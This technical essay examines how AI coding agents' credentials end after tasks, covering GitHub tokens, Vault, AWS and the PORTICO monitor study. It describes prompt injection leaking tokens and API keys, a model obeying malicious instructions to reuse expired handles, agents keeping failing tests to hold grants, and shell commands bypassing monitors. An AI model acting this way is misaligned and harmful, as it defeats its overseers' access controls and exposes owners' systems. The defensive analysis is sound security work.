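If a workflow's author lists any permission, GitHub sets all the others to none, according to GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs*. Without a list, the job gets the default an administrator has chosen. The permissive default allows reading and writing in most categories, while the restricted default allows little more than reading code and packages.

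Everything in a job that uses the token has the same permissions. If the tests and the push shared a job, a malicious testing tool could change the code. Splitting the work into separate jobs gives each part a token that expires sooner and has fewer permissions, but somebody has to plan the split before the agent starts.

The token expires when the job finishes or when it reaches its maximum lifetime. On GitHub's own runners, the maximum is six hours, which is also the longest a job can run. On a company's own machines, a job can run for up to five days, but GitHub can refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub tells developers to use another method, such as a personal access token, which a user creates and which doesn't expire when the job ends. An agent that works for two days therefore can't rely on its access ending with the job.

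The nightly check from the bug-fix example fits the scheme better. As a scheduled workflow, it gets a new token each night and holds none during the day. But until somebody removes the workflow file, it entitles a new job to a new token every night. In public repositories, GitHub disables a schedule after 60 days without activity, according to *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, Anthropic's guide to running its coding agent in workflows.

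GitHub also limits how one job can start another. If a job uses its token to change the code, the change doesn't start new workflows, which prevents endless loops. A job can still start a workflow through two events meant for that purpose. The new run gets its own tokens, with the permissions its workflow sets. These tokens can outlast the first job and allow more than its token did, so this is not attenuation.

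### A token that the job has to revoke

Some jobs need access that the job token can't give, such as access to a second repository. A developer can then register a GitHub App, which is a software identity with its own permissions. GitHub offers a ready-made step, `create-github-app-token`, that gets a token for the App and revokes it in a cleanup step at the end of the job.

| | Job token | App token |
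|---|---|---|
| Who requests it | GitHub, before the job | A step inside the job |
| What normally ends it | GitHub, when the job finishes | The cleanup step, which asks GitHub to revoke it |
| What remains if the machine dies first | At most the rest of its maximum lifetime | The rest of its one-hour life |
| Secret stored beforehand | None | The App's private key |

Like a destructor in Rust, the cleanup step may never run, for instance if the runner loses power. The App token then works until it expires an hour after being issued. The job token doesn't depend on the runner in the same way, because GitHub both issues the token and tracks the job. But GitHub doesn't specify how soon it treats a job as finished when its runner disappears, so the only firm limit is the job token's maximum lifetime. In the worst case, the App token could expire before the job token does.

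GitHub has relaxed the App step's token revocation twice. In October 2023, GitHub (2023) added a setting that skips the revocation, because some users wanted to pass the token to a later job. In January 2024, it stopped a failed revocation from failing the whole job. The contributor who wrote that change thought users were unlikely to want their job to fail for this reason. As with C++ destructors, which must not throw exceptions, the program continues after a failed release, and somebody has to notice the failure some other way.

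GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run a coding agent from instructions in a text file, used to revoke App tokens twice. The second attempt produced "Bad credentials" warnings because the first had already succeeded. In June, GitHub (2026) removed the duplicate and kept the App step's own cleanup. This made the logs easier to read, but if the remaining cleanup fails, the token now stays valid until it expires, one hour after it was created.

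In April, GitHub (2026) also began moving both kinds of token to a signed format that carries its own details. A service that checks only the signature can go on accepting such a token after it is revoked. GitHub's announcement doesn't cover early revocation. When GitHub signs a job token, it can't know how long the job will take, so it must still check something besides the signature if the token is to stop working when the job finishes.

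### Theft while the job is running

A token that expires with its job can still leak before the job ends. *ArtiPACKED*, published in August 2024 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined artifacts, the files a job saves for later use, such as test reports or finished programs. GitHub keeps artifacts for up to 90 days, and anyone can download those of an open-source project. Many contained job tokens, because the standard step that copies a repository onto the runner saved the token in a hidden folder by default, and developers uploaded the whole directory, including that folder.

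The leaked job tokens were useless at first, because GitHub released artifacts only after the whole workflow had finished and the tokens had expired. Then GitHub introduced a version of the feature that let people download artifacts during the run. Unit 42's researcher was initially still about two seconds too late to use the tokens, because most jobs upload their artifacts as the last step. But in a Red Hat project, the job continued after the upload, and the researcher used its token to create a branch, a separate line of changes to the code, which an outsider had no permission to do. With a faster method, the researcher compromised dozens of projects, including one of Google's, and their maintainers fixed the leaks.

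Some artifacts also contained a second token, which GitHub's software uses to manage artifacts and stored files. It lasted about six hours, even if the job had ended, so the researcher could take it from a finished workflow and replace that workflow's artifacts. Both tokens leaked in the same way, but the one that ended with the job was much harder to use. This is good evidence for ending access with the task, although the two tokens also had different permissions.

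An attacker can misuse a token even if it works for only about a second. Praetorian's *CodeQLEAKED* describes a leaked token that worked for 1.022 seconds at a time. The token was for CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding flaws in code. John Stawinski, an engineer at Praetorian, a security company, showed that an attacker could use that second to push code to CodeQL's repository. GitHub fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to Praetorian's *Unpacking CodeQLEAKED*.

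GitHub classed Unit 42's report as informational and left users responsible for what they upload, but it later changed some defaults. From September 2024, it left hidden files out of uploaded artifacts unless a developer asked for them (GitHub, 2024). According to GitHub's *Checkout v7*, version 6 of the step that copies the repository moved the saved token to a separate temporary file.

Version 7 deals with a different danger. Anyone can copy a public repository and propose a change to it, and some workflows run the proposed code with the job's token and secrets before anybody reviews it. In June, GitHub (2026) made the step block fetches of such code by default in two common kinds of privileged workflow. Developers can turn the protection off, and it doesn't cover code that a job downloads by other means.

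These fixes make tokens harder to steal, but they don't limit what a thief can do with one before the job ends, and any branch or code change the thief makes remains afterwards. Limiting a token's permissions matters more here, because a read-only token could not have created the branch. Most of the workflows that Unit 42 considered for its test allowed their tokens to change code. The runner firewall that GitHub (2026) announced in its March security roadmap would help against thieves who send tokens to their own servers, but it probably wouldn't have stopped these leaks, because the tokens left through GitHub's own artifact storage.

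### Which tokens coding agents get

Copilot CLI, the command-line version of GitHub's coding assistant, used to need a stored personal access token to run in a workflow. In July, GitHub (2026) let it use the job token instead. Agentic Workflows had gained the same option a month earlier (GitHub, *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). Their job token can now include permission to send requests to Copilot, so the agent's access to the model can end with the job too. GitHub warns that running an agent in a workflow carries risks however it authenticates, because a misconfigured or compromised workflow can make unintended changes.

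GitHub emphasises limits on what its Copilot cloud agent can do when it works alone on tasks that developers assign. The agent can push to only one branch, and a person has to review and merge its work. GitHub's description of these protections gives no end time for the agent's credentials.

By default, workflows started by the cloud agent's pushes wait for a person's approval, because they may have access to tokens and secrets. Since March, administrators have been able to remove this wait, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). Removing it gives faster test results, but it also lets code the agent has just written run unreviewed in a job with more access than the agent has.

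Anthropic's Claude Code action needs one credential for the repository and another for the model. According to Anthropic's *Security*, the repository credential is normally a short-lived token obtained through Anthropic's GitHub App and limited to the repository where the action is working. GitHub's one-hour limit on App tokens should apply to it. The model credential is usually an API key or a long-lived OAuth token stored in the repository's secrets.

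A developer can give Claude the job token instead of the App token, but then Claude's commits don't start the project's tests, because GitHub doesn't let commits made with the job token start workflows. Anthropic advises developers who run into this to go back to its App or use their own.

For workflows that people without write access can start, however, Anthropic tells developers to use the job token and never a personal access token. An outsider could hide instructions in a bug report that make the agent reveal part of its token. A personal access token is the same in every run, so the outsider could collect it piece by piece. A job token expires when its job ends, so fragments leaked in earlier runs are useless.

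### Secrets stored beside the job token

The API key that Claude uses to reach the model does not expire when the job ends. In April 2026, Microsoft reported to Anthropic that malicious text in a repository could cause Claude's action to expose that key. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May. Anyone who stole the key could have kept using it until someone revoked it.

Deleting the secret from GitHub doesn't revoke it either. Anthropic tells developers who uninstall the action to also delete the API key in the Anthropic console. Vercel similarly told its customers to replace their keys before deleting a project.

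Some companies narrow Claude's permissions by creating their own GitHub App for it. Anthropic's example of this setup uses the App step described above, so the token ends with the job, but it also requires storing the App's private key in the repository's secrets. Anyone who copies that key can create new tokens after the job has ended, much as Drift's attackers could with stolen refresh tokens.

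In a roadmap published in March, GitHub said it planned to restrict which jobs can receive a stored secret. At the time, it managed secrets for a whole repository or organisation. It intended to let administrators tie them to particular branches or workflows, so that a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive them. Fewer jobs could then leak a key, but a leaked key would still work after the job ended.

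OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for proving identity between services, can replace the stored key. GitHub gives the job a signed token that identifies it, and the action sends this token to Anthropic. If the token matches a rule the customer has set up, Anthropic grants access to the model. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft can authenticate in a similar way.

GitHub can't cancel access that another company has granted, so the access presumably ends at that company's time limit rather than when the job ends. The rule also stays in place, and any job that matches it can get access again. A team that stops using Claude has no key to revoke, but should still delete the rule.

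## Vault and AWS: access that expires and access that can be revoked

A time limit set by the issuer ends an agent's access even if nobody cleans up, but rarely just as the task ends. Revocation can end access at that moment, but only if it reaches the system that enforces the access. HashiCorp's Vault creates credentials on request and revokes them afterwards. AWS issues temporary credentials that expire by themselves.

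### Why a time limit works when the holder has crashed

Leases come from research on shared files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes them as contracts that grant certain rights for a fixed time. In the paper's system at Stanford, workstations kept local copies of files from a central server. While a workstation held a lease on a file, it could read its copy without asking the server, and the server would not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation had crashed or the network was down, the server made the change after the lease ran out, so a 10-second lease delayed the change by at most about 10 seconds.

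The server doesn't need an answer because both sides have the lease's end time in advance. If the server itself crashes, it only needs the length of the longest lease it has granted, so that it can delay all changes for that long after restarting.

This depends on reasonably accurate clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the workstation may keep using a lease that has already expired on the server, and so read an outdated file. A slow server clock or a fast workstation clock only causes extra messages. Gray and Cheriton therefore make the holder stop using the lease early, by a margin that covers clock differences and the time the lease took to arrive. A lease shorter than that margin is worse than none, because the server has to honour a lease that the holder can't use.

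When a credential stops working depends on the clock of the service that accepts it. Gray and Cheriton could let workstations check their own leases because they assumed the workstations would follow the rules. Someone who steals a token won't, so the service has to refuse expired tokens. If the service's clock is two minutes slow, a token with a fixed end time works for two minutes too long. That hardly matters for a one-hour token, but it adds 40% to the life of a five-minute one.

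### How Vault creates and withdraws access

Suppose the bug-fixing agent needs to query a database. The harness can give it a Vault token instead of a stored password. The token determines what the agent may request. Vault then creates a new database login for the agent and returns it with a lease.

Every credential that Vault creates this way has a lease with a time to live, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*. The holder can ask to renew the lease before it expires. Vault counts the requested time from the request, so a program that is nearly finished can also use a renewal to shorten its lease. An administrator can revoke a lease early, or revoke a whole group at once, such as every AWS key that Vault has issued.

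Vault's tokens form a tree, which HashiCorp's *Tokens* describes. If a program uses one token to create another, the new token becomes a child of the first. Revoking a token also revokes all its descendants and their leases, so nobody can escape revocation by creating more tokens. For the bug fix, the tree might look like this:

```
token for the bug fix            (the harness revokes this one)
├── database login
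└── token for the sub-agent
    └── database login
```

When the harness revokes the top token, the sub-agent loses its access too, even if the harness has no record of what the sub-agent requested. *Always-On Agents* found that researchers had largely not addressed this kind of cascading revocation, but Vault supports it for the credentials it issues. However, each Vault token has at most one parent, so the mechanism doesn't fit a sub-agent that works for several agents at once.

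The harness can revoke the agent's token without keeping a copy of it. Vault creates an accessor with each token, a reference that can be used to look up, renew or revoke the token but not to read secrets. HashiCorp suggests that a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, store the accessor with the job's number and use it to revoke the token when the job is complete. This is very close to RAII, with the scheduler doing what `thread::scope` does in Rust.

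Some tokens, called orphans, have no parent. Privileged users can create them, but Vault also creates one whenever a program logs in by some method other than an existing token. If the sub-agent logs in with its own machine identity, revoking the bug fix's token doesn't revoke the sub-agent's. This mistake is tempting because separate logins make it easier to see which agent did what. But the nightly check should keep running after the bug fix ends, so an orphan token with its own time limit suits it.

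If nobody sets a lifetime for a Vault token, it gets the system maximum of 32 days, as HashiCorp warns in a tutorial. Unless the harness revokes it, a token issued for a 20-minute bug fix would then last more than 2,000 times as long as the task.

### When Vault can't reach the database

Vault's lease on a database login is weaker than a lease in Gray and Cheriton's system, because Vault has to connect to the database and cancel the login to end the access. Vault can do this even if the agent has crashed.

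In HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases*, readers break that connection by obtaining a database login that lasts about a minute and then shutting the database down. Vault tries to revoke the login six times, with longer pauses after each attempt, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*. It then marks the lease as irrevocable and stops trying. Before version 1.8.0, Vault kept trying indefinitely, and tens of thousands of failed revocations could slow it down when it restarted.

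Once the database is running again, the login presumably still works, unless the database has its own end date for it. An administrator can force Vault to drop the lease. Vault then reports success and its count of irrevocable leases falls to zero, but it has only deleted its own record. HashiCorp intends this command for credentials that somebody has already removed by hand. Using it just to clear the error makes the leftover login harder to find.

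It would be safer to give the login an end date in the database as well. The database could then reject the login after that date without a command from Vault.

### AWS credentials that expire by themselves

AWS's temporary credentials expire after a set time, which can be from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. A program often gets them by assuming a role, in which case they last one hour by default and at most 12, according to a post on AWS's security blog. AWS rejects expired credentials, so no cleanup step has to run.

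Nobody can revoke temporary AWS credentials once they have been issued, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request, so an administrator can still cut off access by changing those permissions.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that revokes a role's existing sessions by adding a rule that denies every action to anyone who took on the role before a certain time. AWS sets that time about 30 seconds in the future, to cover sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through its systems. AWS warns that everyone using the role may lose unsaved work. If 100 agents share a role, the harness can't end one agent's access this way without interrupting the other 99.

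Administrators can also deny a single session, or every session with a particular "source identity", a label that a program sets when it takes on a role. The label can't be changed afterwards, and it carries over if the session takes on another role. If the harness gave each task its own label, a rule against that label could cover the agent and its sub-agents, somewhat like revoking a branch of Vault's tree. But the harness would have to add the rule to every role involved, and AWS says policy changes can take a few minutes to work. That is acceptable in an emergency but clumsy as the normal way to end a two-minute task. The rule also has to deny access explicitly. Removing permissions from the role may not be enough, because a resource such as a storage bucket can have its own policy that lets the session in.

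Vault can issue AWS credentials by creating an AWS user for each lease or by passing on temporary credentials from AWS. HashiCorp's *AWS secrets engine* gives an example of each.

| | AWS user created for the lease | Temporary credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the access | Vault deletes the user | AWS refuses the credentials after they expire |
| If the agent finishes early | Revoking the lease ends the access | The credentials work until they expire |
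| If Vault is down when the lease ends | The access continues until Vault deletes the user | The credentials expire on time |
| Lifetime in HashiCorp's example | 32 days, renewable | 60 minutes, not renewable |

Vault's messages can make this difference easy to miss. In *Revoke Lease for an AWS Assume Role Secret*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a Vault user reports that Vault confirmed revoking the lease on temporary credentials, but the credentials still worked. A harness that relied on this message would record the agent's access as closed while it was still open.

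### Why self-contained tokens are hard to recall

A service can check a self-contained token, such as the signed ones Hardt describes, without contacting the issuer. This saves time and keeps the service running if the issuer is down, but the issuer has no record it can delete to stop the token working. To revoke the token early, the issuer has to send every service a list of cancelled tokens, and each service has to keep its list up to date, which brings back some of the traffic the design was meant to avoid.

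A Vault batch token is an encrypted block of data that Vault doesn't store. Nobody can renew or revoke it individually, but if it has a parent, it stops working when someone revokes the parent. A batch token with a parent doesn't work across linked groups of Vault servers, because the other groups can't verify that the parent is still valid. Only batch tokens without a parent work across groups, and they keep working until they expire.

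Even when an issuer can revoke a token, someone must tell it that the task is over. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists task completion among the events that should trigger revocation. It also notes that ordinary OAuth permissions, such as `files.read`, don't specify when a task is complete.

### How much unused access short-lived tokens leave

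A 15-minute token sounds short, but many agent tasks are shorter. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, considers 100 agents that run two-minute tasks with 15-minute tokens, 1,000 times a day. Each token remains valid for 13 minutes after its task:

100 agents × 1,000 cycles × 13 minutes = 1,300,000 minutes, or about 21,667 hours a day.

The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't fit into a day, because a thousand two-minute cycles take 2,000 minutes and a day has 1,440. Unless the cycles overlap, each agent can complete at most 720, which reduces the total to 15,600 hours. At any moment, about 650 tokens would be valid without a task, compared with 100 in use.

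Artis proposes tokens that last five minutes by default, which an agent can renew a limited number of times, and a way to revoke them in under 30 seconds. Artis writes that credentials which expire at completion reduce the unused time to "near zero". But the proposal leaves normal cases to automatic expiry and keeps revocation for incidents, so a two-minute task would still leave three unused minutes. With 720 cycles a day, the options compare as follows:

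| How access ends | Unused time per token | Unused time per day, all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry after 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 15,600 hours |
| Expiry after 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 3,600 hours |
| Revocation at the end of the task | Up to 30 seconds | Up to 600 hours |

These totals indicate how many chances a thief has, but are little help in estimating the damage from any one theft. A thief who steals a single 15-minute token as its task ends has 13 minutes to use it, however many agents the company runs. The attackers who exported Cloudflare's support cases took less than four minutes, so 13 can be enough. Like Okta, Artis recommends tying each token to a private key, which would also help during the task.

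A harness can also reduce the unused time without making anything safer. If it reuses one 15-minute token for seven tasks in a row, the token has only one unused minute. But a malicious instruction in the first task could make the agent use access that it needs only for the seventh.

### Limiting the number of operations

An agent can do a lot before even a short-lived credential expires. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), by Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, calculates how much by multiplying the agent's operations per second by the credential's lifetime in seconds. The agent can still perform that many operations if someone revokes the credential just after it is issued and services check only its expiry time. At 10,000 operations a second, a 60-second credential allows 600,000 operations.

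Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations instead. A credential might be good for 50 operations, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for another. If someone has revoked the agent's access, the issuer refuses. The agent can therefore perform at most 50 operations after the revocation, however fast it works.

Parakhin compared the two methods in a simulation, without real agents or services. The agent performed 100 operations per time step. After revocation, it carried out 6,000 operations with a 60-step lease and 50 with the 50-operation limit. Because the agent's speed was constant, these results follow from the formulas, so the simulation mainly confirms that the program implements them correctly. In another scenario, the operation limit allowed 184 times fewer unauthorised operations than a lease. But that lease lasted 3,000 steps and the simulation only 300, so the lease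 could not expire before the simulation ended.

The operation limit had no advantage over the lease when agents were slow. In a simulated bank where each agent had a 50% chance of acting at each step, agents performed an average of about 30 unauthorised operations after revocation with a lease and 32 with a limit of 60 operations. The lease had only 20 steps left at revocation, which lowered its count.

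An operation limit can give a slow agent more access than a time limit would. An agent that acts once every five seconds can perform only 12 operations during a 60-second lease, but a limit of 50 operations lets it continue for over four minutes. If it stops after the tenth operation, the other 40 remain available, and Parakhin sets no time limit for using them. A credential with both limits would avoid this by expiring at whichever came first.

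The operation limit stops a thief only if the service counts the operations. In Parakhin's simulation, each agent keeps its own count and asks for a new credential when it reaches zero, but a thief with a copied token would not do that. If several services accept the token and count separately, the thief gets 50 operations at each. They could share a central counter, but if they have to contact it for every operation, they could check for revocation at the same time and stop the thief at once. The method makes most sense when a single service can count locally. Vault already offers tokens with a limited number of uses, but these limit requests to Vault, not the queries an agent can run with a database login while the login's lease lasts.

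The harm fifty operations can do also depends on which operations they are. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones, and a single operation can delete a database. The paper cites Replit's deleted database as an example of the problem, but nobody had revoked that agent's credential. An operation limit would have helped only if the agent had run out of operations before the deletion and the issuer had refused to grant more.

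### What short lifetimes cost

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals, but the added load may be small. Gray and Cheriton measured file accesses while a workstation recompiled a large program. In their model, a 10-second lease would cut the server's checking traffic to 10% of what it would be if the workstation checked every read. The server's total load would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The overhead depends on how many times the holder uses a lease before renewing it. An agent that makes 200 requests with each five-minute token adds one renewal per 200 requests, whereas Parakhin's 50-operation limit adds one per 50. At 10,000 operations a second, the 50-operation limit would require 200 renewals a second.

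Long leases can cause Vault more trouble than short ones because it has to store every lease until it ends. HashiCorp warns that too many leases can leave Vault's servers out of memory and unable to answer new requests. Since version 1.16, new installations of the paid edition have limited the number of leases to 300,000 by default, according to HashiCorp's *Identifying mounts involved in Vault Lease Explosions*. At the limit, Vault refuses new leases to every client. If Artis's 100 agents each completed 720 tasks a day and each task left behind a 32-day lease, they would reach the limit in just over four days. With 15-minute leases, they would hold only about 750 at a time.

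Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the issuer. If Vault is down for ten minutes, every agent that needs to renew a five-minute token loses its access. An agent with 12-hour credentials probably won't be affected, unless they expire during the outage. A company that chooses very short lifetimes therefore needs a more reliable issuer, or has to accept that some work will stop during outages.

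A credential that expires in the middle of a task can leave the work half done, for example with only one of two files that have to match changed. The harness can reduce this risk by checking the time left before it lets the agent start a step that shouldn't be interrupted. Companies can also choose longer lifetimes, but then access lasts longer after tasks that finish early. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* lists work that finishes early among the reasons to revoke an outside vendor's access by hand.

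Renewal avoids some of these interruptions, but it can turn a lease into permanent access. Gray and Cheriton noticed that a workstation that renewed its leases in advance would keep renewing them while idle. Vault has periodic tokens for long-running services, which never expire as long as the holder renews them on time. Client software often handles renewal automatically. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* describes a library that renews an application's credentials just before they expire and revokes them when the application shuts down, like a guard whose scope is the life of the application. If an agent service runs for months and handles thousands of tasks, the library may keep the same access alive through all of them.

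Automatic renewal shows only that a program is still running, and a hijacked agent can renew its token as easily as any other agent. The harness should control renewals and allow them only while the task is open. Vault also lets administrators set a maximum lifetime that renewals can't extend, even for a periodic token. For the bug fix, the harness could renew a five-minute token as needed, up to a maximum of one hour. If the fix took longer, the developer would have to approve a new token. If the harness crashed, the access would end within five minutes, although any permanent key the agent had already created would still work.

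## PORTICO: a controlled test of removing access when a subtask ends

Vault and AWS can end a credential on schedule, but neither can detect when an agent no longer needs it. PORTICO, the system Santos-Grueiro built for *Lingering Authority*, infers this from events in the agent's work, such as a test passing, so it can revoke access to one file while the rest of the task continues. Santos-Grueiro also compared PORTICO with a version that makes the same grants but never revokes them. This comparison is the most direct test available of whether ending access early makes a difference.

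### From request to refusal

PORTICO is a monitor that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call. It follows a contract, a file written before the task starts. The contract lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it may ask for later, what it may never touch, and which events end a temporary grant.

In Santos-Grueiro's timeout example, the contract forbids the packaging notes, changes to the list of required packages, and contact with any network host. The agent starts with `src/api.py` and its tests, and may request `src/serialization.py`.

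When the agent makes that request, it doesn't get the file straight away. PORTICO looks for a matching rule, creates a grant, and adds two handles to the options it offers the model at the next step. One handle allows reading and writing the file, and the other only allows reading its tests. The sequence is roughly this:

```
request  src/serialization.py                      grant g0001
offer    g0001:r1  src/serialization.py            read, write
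         g0001:r2  tests/test_serialization.py     read
write    through g0001:r1                          permitted
event    serialization tests pass                  g0001 closed
write    through g0001:r1                          denied: stale handle
```

A handle is a reference that only PORTICO can interpret. PORTICO checks it against the task, the file, the type of action and the epoch, which is the period when a particular grant is live. When the grant closes, its epoch ends and the handle becomes permanently invalid, so the agent has to make a new request if it needs the file again.

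After its access is revoked, the agent still remembers the file's name and whatever it read there. But it can't use the file's path to read or write the file without a live handle that covers it.

PORTICO both determines when access has ended and enforces that itself, while Vault has to reach a database to cancel a login. A handle copied into a log should be useless to an attacker on another computer, and handles stop working if the monitor crashes.

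However, PORTICO controls only the calls that pass through it. The program that runs the agent's tools may be able to open every file in the repository, so a shell command that got around the monitor could succeed. PORTICO tries to work out which files and network addresses a command would affect, and it refuses commands it can't classify unless someone approves them. Santos-Grueiro did not test it with databases, browser tools or online business services. For those, the service would have to accept requests only through the monitor or issue credentials that the harness can revoke.

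### Which events can end a grant

The contract in the example ends the grant when the serialization tests pass, the subtask is complete, or the agent moves to the next phase. PORTICO accepts these events only from sources that the model doesn't control. It runs the tests itself, and the harness reports the end of a subtask or phase. A person can also revoke a grant after logging in. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement and leaves the grant in place.

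As with a harness that revokes the token itself, access doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the model's statements can't close or extend a grant. The drawback is that even a correct statement that the model has finished with a file doesn't end its access to it.

The model still has some influence over the trusted events, because it writes the code that the tests check. An agent following a malicious instruction could leave a bug in place so that the tests keep failing and the grant stays open. In this example, the agent can't edit the serialization tests, and the grant would end with the phase even if the tests still fail. But the example sets no time limit, so the access could last as long as the phase does. A lease with a maximum lifetime, as in Vault, would add a limit.

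A grant may also close after PORTICO permits a call but before the call takes effect. In the experiments, PORTICO handled one request at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines the related case of an approval that someone withdraws before the agent acts.

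### The same grants with and without revocation

The comparison version of PORTICO starts with the same permissions and makes the same grants at the same steps, but keeps those grants open after they should have closed. The main model in the experiments was Qwen3-Coder 30B, whose weights anyone can download.

In ten runs, the agent used a temporary grant, then tried to use the same access again after the grant closed. PORTICO and a version of it without revocation both completed all ten tasks and made the same decisions until the grant closed. After that, PORTICO refused every reuse, and the version without revocation allowed every one.

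Santos-Grueiro then tested actions that change something. In six scripted cases, a program obtained a grant, wrote to a file once, and tried to write again after the closure. Six more scripted cases covered files, Git version-control records, and requests to simulated network hosts. In the last six, Qwen3-Coder used a handle legitimately and then received a malicious instruction to use it again.

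| Attempted reuse after closure | Allowed with revocation | Allowed without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Late read by the agent | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second write, in a prepared sequence | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| File, Git or network action, by a script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| File, Git or network action, by a model told to reuse the handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The perfect scores across ten runs show only that the program does what its design requires. PORTICO refuses expired handles because Santos-Grueiro programmed it to, and the other version accepts them because its handles never expire. Santos-Grueiro calls the test with prepared writes a conformance check. Other conformance checks confirmed that an agent couldn't get around the rule by spelling a file's path differently or by using one file's handle on another file.

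The tests don't measure how often lingering access does harm in ordinary work. In the ten runs, neither version did anything the contract listed as forbidden, and the late read was of something the agent had been allowed to read a few steps earlier. A second write or network request could do real damage, but a script or a malicious prompt caused each of those in the tests. Qwen3-Coder carried out the malicious instruction in all six cases where its old handle still worked, which makes the danger believable, at least for that model, but those cases were designed to provoke reuse.

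Santos-Grueiro also tested whether it helps to hide expired options from the model. A third version kept showing the model a broad list of actions it could propose, but checked handles in the same way as PORTICO. It also blocked every stale action, so the check at the moment of use was enough to stop them. Hiding options didn't clearly reduce the number of forbidden actions the model proposed. In one set of four tasks, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the version with the broad list blocked 84, but in eight other tasks PORTICO blocked 48 and the other version blocked 39.

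### What early closure costs

The largest test of usefulness covered 37 coding tasks, many of which needed files outside the agent's starting permissions. Santos-Grueiro ran each task five times. With a static allowlist, which permits the same tools and files for every task, the agent completed 97% of the runs. It completed 87% with PORTICO, and 21% with PORTICO's starting permissions and no way to request more.

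The low figure shows why a narrow initial grant is rarely enough on its own. With temporary grants, the agent recovered most of the lost work and stayed within its contract in every run, compared with 92% of runs with the allowlist. Some of the allowlist's extra successes may therefore have involved access that the task didn't justify.

The ten-point gap cannot be attributed to revocation alone, because PORTICO is also stricter than the allowlist about which files an agent can reach initially. Santos-Grueiro traces the failures to several causes, including grants that were too narrow, contracts that gave the agent no way to ask for what it needed, and erratic behaviour by the model.

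A smaller set of tests on real code comes closer to isolating how ending access affects success. The tests covered 42 combinations of contract and model. PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a version that kept its grants for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Failing in 11 of 42 is a large loss, though the tests are weak evidence of how common such failures would be elsewhere.

These failures occurred when a grant closed too early and the agent either had no approved way to get it back or didn't ask. In the timeout example, the grant might close when the serialization tests pass, and a broader test might then fail because of the same change. The agent would need to edit the file again, but if the contract doesn't allow a second request, the job stops there. Closing a brace too early in C++ causes a similar problem, but the compiler usually reports it, whereas whoever wrote the contract learns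 of the mistake only when an agent gets stuck.

Santos-Grueiro prefers such failures to leftover access because people can see an unfinished task but tend not to notice leftover access. To fix the failures, Santos-Grueiro recommends reopening the grant after another trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase, or dividing the subtask differently. Keeping the file available for the whole task would also work, but would give up the benefit of closing the grant.

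That argument is reasonable for security, but users may not accept it. A team whose agent fails on a quarter of its jobs would probably want a way to turn revocation off, as some GitHub users did.

Security restrictions often reduce what agents can do, even when access stays the same throughout a task. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under strict rules modelled on those of large organisations. The rules allowed connections only to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167.3%. Success fell most for Claude Sonnet 5 and least for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 had the largest rise in cost.

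PORTICO's ten-point loss is within that range, though the two studies used different tasks and models. In the other study, seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict rules. On the rest, agents often kept trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. They saw ordinary error messages with no explanation of the rules. PORTICO gives the model a general reason for each refusal and shows which requests it can make, which might save some of that wasted effort, but nobody has tested this directly.

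### What happened on real repositories

Santos-Grueiro also ran 14 tasks on fixed copies of real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In one Flask task, the agent changed the code that handles user sessions and received a temporary grant to read a second file. PORTICO then blocked the agent's access to the project's packaging settings, which neither the contract's starting permissions nor the grant covered.

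Each task ran once with PORTICO and once with each of five alternatives, including full access and the version that never revokes access. All six systems completed all 14 tasks without producing an effect that the contract forbade, so revocation had no harm to prevent in this test.

A small test with stronger models had a similar result. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted three tasks, and none broke the contract under PORTICO, with or without revocation. With full access, GPT-5.5 broke the contract in two of the three tasks. The narrower permissions apparently prevented those violations, since leaving a temporary grant open made no difference.

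The same is true of the 17 scenarios that Santos-Grueiro designed to tempt an agent into unsafe actions. With full access, every run included a forbidden action, and with the static allowlist, 82% did. None of PORTICO's 85 runs did, but neither did any run of the version with only the starting permissions and no temporary grants. The same contracts defined both which actions to block and which to count as violations, so a low number of violations was close to guaranteed.

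Fourteen single runs are too few to detect a rare problem, and lingering access probably causes harm only rarely. For example, Zscaler's old Drift token did no damage until somebody stole it. To estimate how much harm revocation prevents, researchers would need to observe many agents at work, or at least know how often malicious instructions reach them, and *Lingering Authority* provides neither kind of data.

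### Choosing permissions from a task description

PORTICO enforces its contract as written, including any mistakes. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule about the serialization file from the timeout contract, the agent couldn't finish. When a faulty rule allowed access to the packaging notes instead, PORTICO let the agent read them. Eight templates described all 70 tasks in one collection, which suggests that teams could reuse contracts for routine work. But Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

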